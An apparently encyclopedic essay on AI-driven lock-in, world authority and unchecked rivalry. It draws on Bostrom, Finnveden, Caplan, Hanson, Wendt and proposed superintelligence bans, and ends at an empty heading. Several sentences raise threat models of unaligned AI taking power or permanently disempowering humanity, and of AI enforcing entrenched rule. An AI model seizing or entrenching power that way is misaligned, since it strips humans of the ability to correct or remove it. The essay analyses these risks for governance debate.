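# Permanent World Rule or Unchecked Rivalry: Lock-in, Advanced AI and How to Weigh the Two Dangers

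## What lock-in, world authority and unchecked rivalry mean

Lock-in is an event that greatly narrows the likely long-run outcomes for some important feature of civilisation, such as who rules or what the powerful value. Researchers who study the long-term future worry that advanced AI could cause it, because a state, company or world body that controlled the most capable systems might hold its position for centuries or much longer. Many also worry about unchecked rivalry, in which no common authority or binding agreement limits competition between states or firms, and each side builds dangerous weapons or unsafe AI for fear that the others will do so first. Preventing such a race could itself lead to lock-in, because an authority able to stop it would have to watch everyone and overpower anyone who defied it, and could use those powers to make itself impossible to remove.

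Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is probably the most careful treatment of its subject. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or controllers intend. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to defeat or dominate everyone else. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026) defines its military form as AI-enabled forces and intelligence that can neutralise an adversary's defences and deterrent, so that even a nuclear-armed rival could no longer count on being able to retaliate.

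### Two ways to define lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by a fall in uncertainty. A feature of the world locks in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and only a much smaller set of outcomes has a non-trivial probability afterwards. These are the probabilities that an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. If the definition used our own probabilities instead, forecasters could lock in the future just by getting better at predicting it. To take an invented example, suppose the observer gives each of three rival ideologies a one-third chance of dominating the next million years. Five years later, one side has won a war and the observer gives its ideology a 95% chance, so something in those five years locked in the dominant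 ideology.

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Finnveden and colleagues quote his test for lock-in, which is that key aspects of civilisation's future have become "almost impossible to change".

This is closer to what most people mean by the phrase, but it depends entirely on what somebody is able to do. A test of impossibility misses rulers who could liberalise their country tomorrow but never will, because they like what they have built. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, treats such rulers as one of the central cases. Finnveden and his co-authors add that some of the beings in a future society may be AI systems designed to dislike certain changes. There is no clear answer to whether such a being "can" make a change that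 it will never want.

The uncertainty definition avoids that puzzle, and it does not require anything to stay fixed. MacAskill imagines the United States or China becoming the dominant world power after aligned superintelligence is created. Either regime might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, yet which of them won could still shape everything afterwards. But the definition does not specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a drop is "significant", so MacAskill sees no sharp boundary between lock-in and the ordinary way early events shape later ones. The definition also ignores how the uncertainty fell. Its proponents concede that it treats a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions the same as the settled views of a society that has reflected for a very long time and remains open to changing its mind.

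The uncertainty test is easier to use for deciding whether lock-in has happened, but Ord's test is a better guide to whether lock-in is worth worrying about, because the test focuses on who could still reverse the outcome.

### Rulers, values and singletons

Political lock-in fixes who rules, or the institutions through which they rule. Value lock-in fixes the goals or moral views that powerful actors hold. Finnveden and colleagues call value lock-in global when all powerful actors have come to hold values from a much narrower range and are very unlikely ever to adopt values outside it. Writers often treat political and value lock-in as one. Holden Karnofsky's definition in *Weak point in most important century* (Cold Takes), for example, covers both who is in power and which religions or ideologies are dominant.

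Rulers and values can each become permanent without the other. A ruling family could keep power for a thousand years while changing its religion three times, and values could stop changing in a world with no dictator. MacAskill points out that once people can design their successors, whether AI systems or children, each generation could pass on its moral views unchanged, which would end the moral progress that comes from newcomers seeing things afresh. He considers the persistence of values much more important than the persistence of any particular ruler or regime. Term limits and elections offer some protection against permanent rulers, but they would do little if the whole population agreed on everything.

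World authority is a broad label for any body with effective power over all states on at least some matters. An agency that could inspect every large data centre and shut one down, but do nothing else, would qualify. World government is more extensive. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes it as the idea of "all humankind united under one common political authority". The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a more abstract notion, the singleton, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Even a moral code could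 be one, if enough people followed it and favoured others who did, so that joining was advantageous. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach, and presumably neither would a federation whose members kept armies large enough to leave by force.

Tyranny describes how rulers treat the ruled, and it can exist in a single province. Bostrom says explicitly that singletons may be good, bad or neutral, and that the inhabitants of one could set its goals through elected representatives. Such a singleton defends its constitution while the people in office come and go, whereas a tyrannical one defends the people in office. Both might use much the same means of defence, so a critic can accept Bostrom's distinction and still fear those means. Permanent tyranny, the worst case in this debate, is repressive rule over the whole world that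 no one inside or outside it can end.

### Four hard cases

Human extinction passes both tests for lock-in, because nobody is left to change anything and the range of human futures shrinks to one. Ord lists it with unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as ways the future can get locked in. But extinction may not lock in every feature of the future. MacAskill guesses that if humans died out and most other mammals did not, some other species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth remains habitable. He also guesses that, if Earth produced no successor, there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If these guesses are roughly right, extinction mostly determines who occupies this part of the universe and only partly determines whether anyone does.

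A constitution might be changeable only by popular vote. Finnveden and colleagues describe such an institution as stable against everything except certain people's decisions. The voting procedure is locked in, but the laws are not. They think this arrangement could plausibly be good, since some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from ever becoming permanent. But the voters might be beings whom the founders designed to approve of the constitution. They could still formally amend it, so the matter is open under Ord's test, but under the uncertainty test it closed when the founders designed the electorate. The second verdict seems right, so a right to vote is weak evidence of an open future unless the voters' opinions can also change.

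A permanent ban on one weapon would by itself remove only a small set of futures, and if the weapon could end civilisation, the ban would keep many others available. Finnveden and his co-authors include a ban on weapons of mass destruction among the goals that an AGI-based institution could preserve. But a permanent ban needs a permanent enforcer that can detect violations anywhere and defeat any violator, and nothing in the wording of the ban keeps the enforcer to that one task. Much of the disagreement about world authority is about whether this kind of lock-in can stay narrow.

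The last case is a society that has stopped changing its mind after long reflection. Its values are locked in under the uncertainty test but not under Ord's test, because its members could reconsider at any time. The intuition behind Ord's test is stronger here, provided that dissent is still safe and someone would listen to a new argument. An outsider might find these conditions hard to check, since a society could report that everyone is content whether it reached agreement by reflection or by indoctrination.

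### The argument before AI

The dilemma is much older than computers. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant wrote that reason leads states towards a world republic, just as it leads individuals to accept common laws. Yet he preferred a federation of free states, despite its constant risk of war, to a merger of nations under one power that had outgrown the rest. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he warned that laws lose their force as a government extends its reach, leading to "a soulless despotism" that stamps out what is good in people and eventually collapses into anarchy.

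Scholars disagree about what Kant was rejecting. Pauline Kleingeld reads him as opposing only a world state created by force. Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, argued in 2024 that the danger applies to any world state, however it came about. On this reading, rulers with foreign rivals need a thriving economy, so they have to leave their subjects some freedom, and free subjects gradually educate themselves and press for reform. A world state has no rivals, so its rulers lack that incentive. Its affairs are also too remote from ordinary life to sustain much public debate. Whether or not this reading of Kant is right, the claim that competition between states protects the people inside them is the part of the argument that bears most on AI.

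The atomic bomb turned world government from a philosophers' question into a mass movement. In 1946 Albert Einstein called for a world government with "the sole disposition of offensive weapons". Five American groups merged into the United World Federalists in February 1947, and Yoder's *The United World Federalists* traces the organisation's growth from about 18,000 members to 45,000 by 1949. In a 1946 Gallup poll, 52% of Americans favoured joining other countries in abolishing national armed forces and relying on an international police force to keep the peace, while 24% were opposed. Connecticut's voters endorsed the federalist position in 1948 by 130,548 to 11,467. In 1949, 91 members of the House and 21 senators sponsored a resolution to make developing the United Nations into a world federation a fundamental aim of American foreign policy. The sponsors included John F. Kennedy and Gerald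 Ford, as *JFK, One World or None* notes (Wofford and Daley, 2014).

These people's aims were fairly modest in scope. The resolution's wording was "defined and limited powers adequate to preserve peace". Federalists from several countries, meeting at Montreux in 1947, asked for world control of nuclear technology and of other scientific discoveries "capable of mass destruction", according to Democracy Without Borders' *The Montreux Declaration for federal world government revisited*. That wording would cover much of what people now fear from AI. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, a sympathetic sceptic, thought that a world government without a real world community would have to rule by authoritarian means. Clarence Streit's Atlantic Union Committee, founded in 1949, proposed to begin with a federal union of democracies and admit other countries as they qualified.

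None of it survived the Cold War. The Soviet Union treated every Western plan as an attempt to impose American capitalism, and the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed. In the United States, Yoder argues, the federalists responded to nationalist attacks by weakening their case until they were only defending the United Nations. They had insisted there was "no other choice" besides world government and atomic ruin. More than eighty years after Hiroshima, the world has had neither. This is evidence against the claim that those were the only two possibilities, though one lucky outcome is little evidence of how large the risk was.

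George Orwell suggested another possibility in *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, weeks after the bomb was first used. He thought the most urgent question was how hard the bomb was to make. Expensive weapons, he argued, tend to produce ages of despotism, while cheap and simple ones such as the musket give ordinary people a chance. Since only three or four countries could afford the bomb, he expected two or three "monstrous super-states" that could not conquer one another, would tacitly agree not to use the bomb against each other, and could crush any revolt. The result would be an epoch "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity".

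He was right that the great nuclear powers would long avoid war with each other, but so far he has been wrong about the stability. The colonial empires broke up, and the Soviet Union collapsed from within while holding thousands of warheads. He was still right in theory that a balance between rivals can itself become permanent, so rivalry and lock-in are not always alternatives. Finnveden and colleagues give a remote example in which independent groups send settlers into space in different directions, after which no one can ever coordinate them again.

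### What AI adds

Orwell's regimes depended on people, as all others have until now. Soldiers can refuse orders, officials can plot, and leaders die and leave heirs with other ideas. Stead and Hobbs argue that this dependence restrains rulers, and that AI could remove the restraint if loyal systems took over the work of the army, the police and the civil service. MacAskill goes further and describes a constitution that an AGI interprets and enforces indefinitely, with stored copies of the original system used to check that its successors have not drifted. Whether this would work is an open question, but if it did, there would be much less reason to trust that every tyranny eventually falls.

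AI also makes unchecked rivalry more dangerous. A race to build it could produce new weapons, or AI systems that nobody has properly aligned. Such a system could itself become the permanent ruler, a possibility Kant and Orwell never had to consider. Rivalry could also give leaders a motive for lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if AGI accelerated technology and politics together, people could live through a great deal of upheaval in a single year. Leaders who wanted security only for their own lifetimes might then seek far more stability than any past government had, and extending it further might take little extra effort.

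Orwell's question about manufacture has no simple answer for AI. Stead and Hobbs report that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI computing capacity. By Orwell's rule, such concentration favors despotism. But a trained model, unlike a battleship, costs almost nothing to copy once its files are public, which helps the weak and also makes misuse harder to prevent. AI might also make narrower kinds of authority workable. MacAskill thinks two countries could in principle bind themselves by a treaty that AI systems on both sides enforce, if each country could verify what the other's systems were built to do.

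There are four main positions on this dilemma. The first, which follows Einstein and the world federalists, is that the world needs a single authority because nothing weaker can prevent catastrophe. The second, which shares Kant's fear of universal monarchy, is that an entrenched world authority is a greater danger than unchecked rivalry. The third, which builds on Streit's ideas, is that a coalition of democracies should take the lead in AI and set the terms for everyone else. The fourth is that power should stay divided among states and firms that restrain one another through agreements, mutual inspection and the threat of retaliation.

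## The view that the world needs a single authority

The first position starts from the arms race, in which rivals keep building weapons because they mistrust each other, though a body with power over all of them could forbid it. Its supporters argue that technology will make some problems of this kind deadly, that weaker remedies will not reliably solve them, and that the world needs the power to solve them before it knows which ones it will face. Bostrom supplied most of this argument, though he has never fully endorsed its conclusion.

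### Problems that independent powers cannot solve

In his note on the singleton, Bostrom lists four problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. The first is arms races, which are costly even when they never lead to war. The second is a race to colonise space, in which, according to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, the competitors would use up the resources they were competing for. The third is extreme inequality, which could arise if one state or group gained a decisive technological lead and used it against everyone else. The fourth is evolution in a direction that nobody wants.

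As the third item suggests, part of the case for a world authority is that it might prevent a worse one. The group with the lead might well become a singleton itself, and Bostrom argues that a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

Singletons can be good or bad because all they have in common is the ability to solve such problems, and rulers could use that ability for almost any purpose. If one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals may overtake or invade it, some of its people may leave, and reformers can point to better-run countries abroad. Bostrom acknowledges that a bad singleton would lack these checks because there would be no independent countries outside it. A good singleton might reduce this danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it.

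### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

His main example is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but in this history a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery are enough. A government could close its physics departments, but the expelled students would try to work out why. Before long, hundreds of people might each destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

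According to the hypothesis, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably detect and stop individuals or small groups, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
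- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50% in world GDP lasting over a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

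| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Bombs that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | Nuclear rivals that can each disarm the other by striking first | Global governance |
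| 2b | Many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to devastation | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk | A physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the planet into "strange matter" | More caution before anyone uses it |

A race to build superintelligence could belong to Type 2a, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a more reckless competitor. Type 0 is a problem for advocates of world authority because, by definition, even well-coordinated decision-makers would go ahead, so a world government could make the same mistake.

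### From vulnerability to surveillance

Bostrom considers four ways out: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more effectively and governing states. He rejects halting technological development completely, since permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, but he favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones.

Changing people's motives would do little to reduce Type 1 risk. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether the next dangerous invention would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of destroyers needed to ruin civilisation is uncertain by several powers of ten. Halving the number of would-be destroyers lowers it by only about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the number needed is equally likely to fall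 anywhere within a range of three powers of ten, the chance that halving makes the difference is about 10%. If the range is six powers of ten, the chance is about 5%.

That leaves policing and governance. For policing, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. But policing at home does not stop a state from launching a first strike, and a lethal pandemic could begin in a single country that refused to monitor its citizens. He therefore thinks that some vulnerabilities would require both universal surveillance and an authority able to impose it on unwilling states.

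On this view, the world should not wait until the danger is obvious. The superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that they might destroy each other, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would also take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning.

### Bostrom on the risk of tyranny

Bostrom says little about the drawbacks of these powers, explaining that they are already well known and that his silence does not mean they are weak. He does mention some serious ones. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. He describes a surveillance system kept on standby as "turnkey totalitarianism", which carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it for totalitarian rule.

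He offers three replies. Engineers could design the system so that several independent parties had to consent before anyone used it. A careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. And even if the project raised the overall risk of tyranny, the added risk might be worth accepting. He does not estimate either risk and declines to give an overall verdict.

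He also stresses that the powers in question are narrow. The police need only stop acts that almost everyone condemns, and the world authority need only resolve disputes that would otherwise end in devastation. Yet he accepts that, for the hypothesis, one superpower dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency would be enough. Such powers could therefore be used for more than their narrow purpose, since a camera that can find a bomb in any kitchen can also find a banned book there.

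His definition of devastation is also a problem. He sets the threshold well below extinction because, he argues, people who value national sovereignty might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. The low threshold makes the hypothesis easier to believe, but it also makes the remedy harder to justify, since humanity could probably recover from losing 15% of its population, whereas it could not recover from a permanent tyranny.

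### Does one dangerous technology justify general authority?

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom described, and warned against relying too much on governance. History gives him some support, since no civilisation seems to have destroyed itself with its own invention. But a long run of inventions without such a disaster is only weak evidence about technologies unlike any before.

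The history of nuclear weapons suggests that something weaker than a single world authority would sometimes be enough. Fissile material is hard to make, and treaties and controls have helped keep the number of nuclear states to nine. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had a nuclear bomb. Bostrom himself recommends starting with similar measures in biology, such as background checks on laboratory staff and a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, so that nobody needs to own a synthesis machine.

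If a dangerous technology has a bottleneck, the danger justifies authority over that bottleneck. Bostrom answers that such measures protect only against particular black balls, and the next one may have no bottleneck. That is true, but it means the case for general authority rests on the need for protection against unknown inventions. Whether that protection is worth having depends on its drawbacks, mainly the added risk of tyranny, which Bostrom leaves out. Heavy surveillance might also radicalise people and so enlarge the group it is meant to catch.

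### Competition without values

Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) makes a different case for a singleton, which doesn't rely on the threat of a bomb or plague. He imagines a future where minds can run on computers, copy themselves and buy ready-made mental components. Minds that spent time on art or friendship would have fewer resources for copying themselves than minds that only worked. In one of his scenarios, minds contract out more and more of their functions to efficient specialised modules until nobody is conscious any more, though the economy keeps growing. In another, humour, music and play die out because they had survived only as ways of showing off one's qualities, and someone has invented a more efficient way to prove those qualities.

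A single community could not solve this by protecting its musicians, because it would lose ground to communities that did not protect theirs. Bostrom argues that, under certain conditions, the only remedy is a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits help minds to multiply, for example by taxing some ways of life and subsidising others. Only a singleton could enforce such a policy everywhere.

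The logic is sound if competition is fierce enough and the things people value are a serious enough handicap, but neither is certain. If established groups needed few resources to defend what they already owned, the slow growers might survive for a very long time alongside the fast ones. The remedy also comes close to value lock-in, since somebody would have to decide which traits to protect and keep enforcing that decision for as long as competition threatened them.

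### Wendt's inevitable world state

In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that a world state will come whether or not anyone wants it, and guessed that it would take 100 to 200 years. By a state he means an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence.

Wendt argues that states that fear one another look for better weapons, and their rivals copy them, so war becomes more destructive and independence more dangerous. He concedes that this is not enough, because nuclear deterrence lets states prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. He therefore adds the desire for recognition, a motive he takes from the philosopher Hegel. In his account, people and groups want others to treat them as beings with rights, and they will fight until others do.

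Wendt argues that the two forces push the world through five stages. In the first, states recognise no rights in one another. In the second, they respect each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars, and in the third they settle disputes peacefully. In the fourth, they promise to defend one another, and in the fifth they hand decisions about the use of force to a common authority. He argues that every stage before the last is unstable because a sovereign state keeps the right to change its mind and kill foreigners. The great powers have the most to lose from the final step, but he expects them to take it once small states and terrorist groups have weapons that make refusing too dangerous.

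Wendt responds to Kant's warning about despotism by arguing that a world empire that denied its subjects equal recognition would not last, because they would keep struggling until it broke up or gave in. He adds that a world in which states can kill outsiders without answering to anyone is arguably despotic already. The second point is a good one, but the first depends on subjects being able to resist, and Stead and Hobbs fear AI could take that ability away.

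By the time of his 2015 lecture, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt had come to think that the moral case was essential to the prediction. He argued that those who use power should answer to the people it affects, yet the Iraqis had no say in the American invasion of their country. He also cited an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units 5,000 years ago and has fewer than 200 today.

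That trend could stop at a handful of large blocs, as Orwell expected. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), Vaughn Shannon objected that a world state is possible but that nothing in politics is inevitable, because people can choose otherwise. Events also count against the theory. Wendt said in 2015 that the world now considered conquest completely illegitimate, and seven years later Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He allows for setbacks, so such cases don't refute the theory, but this also makes it very hard to test.

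He predicts a more limited world state than most people imagine. Countries could keep their own armies and control of their taxes, schools and culture. He thinks a completed European Union extended to the whole planet would qualify.

### The calls to prohibit superintelligence

Today's proposals for a ban stem from the fear that developers will lose control of superintelligence, which will then kill or permanently disempower humanity. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the extinction doctrine. Later that year, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and more than 800 other prominent figures called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is widespread public consent and a scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, was one of the signatories.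 In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), he urges Britain to ban superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition of states for a global ban.

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, gives the fullest version of the argument in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). He thinks governments could enforce a ban because advanced AI has a bottleneck. He points to TSMC's near-monopoly on the most advanced chips, to ASML, the one Dutch company that builds the machines TSMC needs, and to large data centres, which satellites can see. Countries in the agreement would police their own companies and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter everyone else.

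None of this amounts to a world government, and other campaigners ask for even less from international institutions. In September 2026 Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, used *Statement* (2026) to ask each country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm, shut unsafe ones out of its market and halt the most dangerous work, especially on AI that improves itself. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the *AI 2027* researchers have a plan to slow development so that superintelligence arrives over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

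Such modest means may not achieve so absolute a goal. Miotti points to nuclear non-proliferation, which many people also thought unrealistic, and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But nine states still have nuclear weapons, and a ban on superintelligence with that many exceptions would fail if a single uncontrolled one could end humanity.

He also argues that no country has an interest in building something that could overpower every government. That holds only if governments accept the extinction doctrine. A government that expects to keep control of superintelligence may see it as the way to dominate its rivals, and so have a strong reason to build it. According to Aguirre's statement, 22 countries declared during the UN meetings in September that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. A treaty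 without the United States would leave out several leading developers.

Marketing AI Institute reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the 2025 call for a ban by asking how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it. He suspects that the ban would end with a group of governments building it in a single approved institution, which he calls "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". His objection has less force against a ban with no planned end, and researchers might learn a good deal about safety from weaker systems. But anyone who wants a temporary ban has to explain who would run the first permitted project and who could stop them from keeping its power for themselves.

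Miotti himself expects the bottleneck to weaken. He warns that within a few years, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could let groups too small to monitor build superintelligence. He takes this as a reason to act quickly, but it also means that a ban enforced through chip factories and large data centres may eventually stop working. Governments would then need either a reliable way of controlling superintelligence or the power to inspect ordinary computers everywhere, which is close to the surveillance that Bostrom described.

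## The view that an entrenched world authority is the greater danger

Supporters of the second view expect the powers in Bostrom's plan to outlive whatever emergency justified them. They think a government with no foreign rivals would be the hardest kind to correct or remove, and that fear of catastrophe could help create one. Much of the case comes from Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson, economists at George Mason University. More recently, the investor Peter Thiel has brought a religious version of it to a much larger audience.

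### Why totalitarian states softened or fell

Caplan's essay *The totalitarian threat* (2008) appeared in a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited. He defines a totalitarian government as one that tries to remake human behaviour, a much bigger aim than staying in power. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan argues that they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to keep control, and used the rest to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants.

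The main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's Reich fell in under thirteen years because it lost a war. Soviet killing dropped sharply after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let people resume fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, a set of extracts from the essay, Caplan asks whether these short lives were inherent or accidental. Totalitarianism hardly counts as a global catastrophic risk if they were inherent, but if they were lucky accidents, future rulers could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

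Caplan concludes that succession was the weak point of totalitarian states. Except for those that lost wars, they changed when a new leader relaxed the system he had inherited. According to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan thinks leaders who had risen through such a system wanted to relax it because news from freer countries had shown officials that there were better ways to run a country.

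Contact with foreigners demoralises a regime's future leaders. The regime could try to keep them ignorant of the outside world, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma.

A contribution to an Econlib book-club discussion suggests a rival explanation that does not involve foreigners. In it, the most ruthless person wins the first struggle for power and then removes everyone nearly as ruthless, so only milder people are left to succeed him. If that is the main reason tyrannies soften, a world tyranny might too, as long as its rulers still died. North Korea fits neither explanation well. Power has passed twice within the Kim family without much softening, even though the country borders a far richer and freer one whose people speak the same language.

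### How a regime could escape the dilemma

Caplan sees two ways a totalitarian regime could last, one technological and one political. The technological way is through anything that helps the regime manage succession. Better surveillance could identify doubters before they gained influence, and longer lives for dictators would make successions rarer. 80,000 Hours adds lie detection, which a regime could use to keep everyone but true believers out of office.

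Caplan also worries about genetics, in a passage he reprints in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*. A comparatively moderate regime might bar people with a genetic tendency towards critical thinking from joining the party. A more ambitious one might breed loyal citizens in test tubes and raise them in state orphanages. He thinks a secret sceptic would soon have almost no chance of reaching the top.

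This method seems slow and unreliable, since it takes a generation to work and genes predict a person's politics poorly. An AI system that enforced the founders' wishes would be quicker, if developers could make it reliable. Even so, a permanent regime does need a dependable supply of successors who agree with it.

The political danger is movement towards world government, which would remove the other half of the dilemma. A world government would face no demoralising comparison with a richer neighbour, and it could close its officials' minds without falling behind a rival. Caplan thinks the risk of totalitarianism is very slight while the world has many centres of power and at least moderate once it has only one, though he does not claim that a world government must become totalitarian.

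This does not strictly require a single government, either. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which inspired much of Caplan's argument, three superstates all keep their people in the same misery, so none offers an example of anything better.

Writing for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who supports globalisation, makes a related argument. He says people who dislike their government can often "vote with their feet" by moving abroad, but nobody could emigrate from a world state. He also thinks a world government would make voter ignorance worse, which is plausible because people with one vote among billions have very little reason to study the issues.

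### Caplan's 5%

In a post discussing the book (Econlib, 2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that totalitarian rulers would take control of the whole world at some point in the next millennium and then stay in power for at least a thousand years. He called this his unconditional probability, meaning the one he assigned given everything he knew at the time, and admitted that it involved guesswork.

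Caplan's 5% figure is for a totalitarian regime that lasts at least a thousand years. 80,000 Hours reports it as the risk of *perpetual* totalitarianism and replies that the true risk is much lower, because most long-lasting tyrannies would not be truly perpetual. The two sides may therefore disagree less than they appear to. A thousand-year tyranny is also not automatically an existential catastrophe. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Ord writes that a dystopia counts as one if it closes off almost all of humanity's potential, even if it eventually ends. If it ended and left every possibility open, it would be a dark age instead.

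Because the figure is unconditional, it also averages over futures in which the world unites and futures in which it doesn't. On Caplan's own argument, the risk must be well above 5% if the world unites and well below 5% if it doesn't. So the 5% can't be compared directly with the risk of a nuclear war or an engineered plague when deciding whether to unite. That decision depends on how much uniting would raise the risk Caplan estimates and how much it would lower the other two.

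Caplan thinks that people who worry about those other risks could make tyranny more likely. Fascist and communist movements both told people that they faced a grave danger which only great sacrifices could overcome. He describes a "particularly scary scenario" in which exaggerated fears of doomsday are used to justify a world government, which then turns totalitarian. He concludes from the last century that "moderation and inaction are underrated", since few problems proved as intolerable as they had seemed, and some of the cures were far worse. Countries that did nothing about poverty often grew rich gradually, while drastic campaigns against it led to famine in some others.

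This is a fair warning about panics, but it is weaker evidence about the dangers in question, because only people whose civilisation survived can look back on a fear as overblown. A threat to civilisation might be overblown nine times and real the tenth, and nobody would survive to record the tenth. Caplan also wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, and he put AI with asteroids among the rest. He wrote this in 2008, when AI could do very little, so his ranking deserves much less weight than his account of how tyrannies end.

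### Hanson on mistakes that nobody outside can correct

Hanson worries about more than tyranny. A world government could be popular and well-meaning and still make a fatal mistake, with no one outside it to avoid the mistake or repair it. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he says he has long feared that such a government might rot, commit civilisational suicide, or forbid the colonisation of space. A ban on colonisation would be especially hard to undo, because independent settlements are one of the few places new rivals could come from.

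He explains the suicide risk by analogy with a person whose mood changes every month and who dies the first time it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. If each month carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, the person would have only a 37% chance of living that long. To last for millions of years, a world government would have to survive far more changes of mood.

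The obvious objection is that governments face checks that could make the risk in each period much smaller. In a democracy, a destructive majority usually has to survive an election or two and then get past courts and officials who disagree. But over a long enough time, even a very small risk adds up unless it keeps falling. And "suicide" need not be deliberate, since a government could reach the same end by suppressing growth or slowly losing the ability to govern.

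Hanson concedes that none of this is an immediate concern. Existing forms of government become less competent and less accountable as they grow, and he thinks a world government of any familiar kind would meet heavy resistance and probably not last long. He changed his mind about the danger because of futarchy, his own invention, which The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025) describes as the use of prediction markets for governance. People would choose the goals, and markets would estimate which policies were most likely to achieve them. If futarchy worked, it could make a world government competent enough to last.

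The outcome would then depend on the goals. Hanson thinks that a large futarchy aimed at preventing the collapse of civilisation might be just what humanity needs. But he argues that one told to keep its residents happy and preserve itself for as long as possible might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, and might let its culture drift comfortably towards extinction. To his credit, he is arguing against his own favourite reform. The argument also applies to AI, which could make very large governments easier to run even without futarchy.

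### Hanson against MacAskill

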